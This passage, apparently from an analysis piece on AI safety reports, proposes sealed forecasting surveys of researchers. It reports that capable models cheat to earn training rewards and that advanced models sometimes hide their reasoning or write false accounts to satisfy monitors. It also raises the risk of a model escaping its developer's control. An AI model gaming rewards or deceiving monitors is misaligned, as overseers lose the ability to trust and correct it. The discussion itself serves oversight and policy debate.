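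The most useful part of the report is its explanation of how the harm could happen. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The report's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a false account to satisfy the monitors. Independent testers with access to the models could check this claim now, without a release. OpenAI's findings about GPT-6.2 Astra give it some support.

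The companies could turn the rest of these fears into forecasts without naming anyone. An outside body could ask every safety researcher at a company, anonymously, for the probability that a particular model would cause a defined harm within six months under each release option. It would seal the answers and publish all of them later. A similar survey in 1976 would at least have shown how much the swine flu advisers disagreed.

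The survey would have to include keeping the model in-house as an option. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. If the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control, withholding it from the public leaves much of the risk in place. People can also test the forecast for this option, because the model is already running inside the company.
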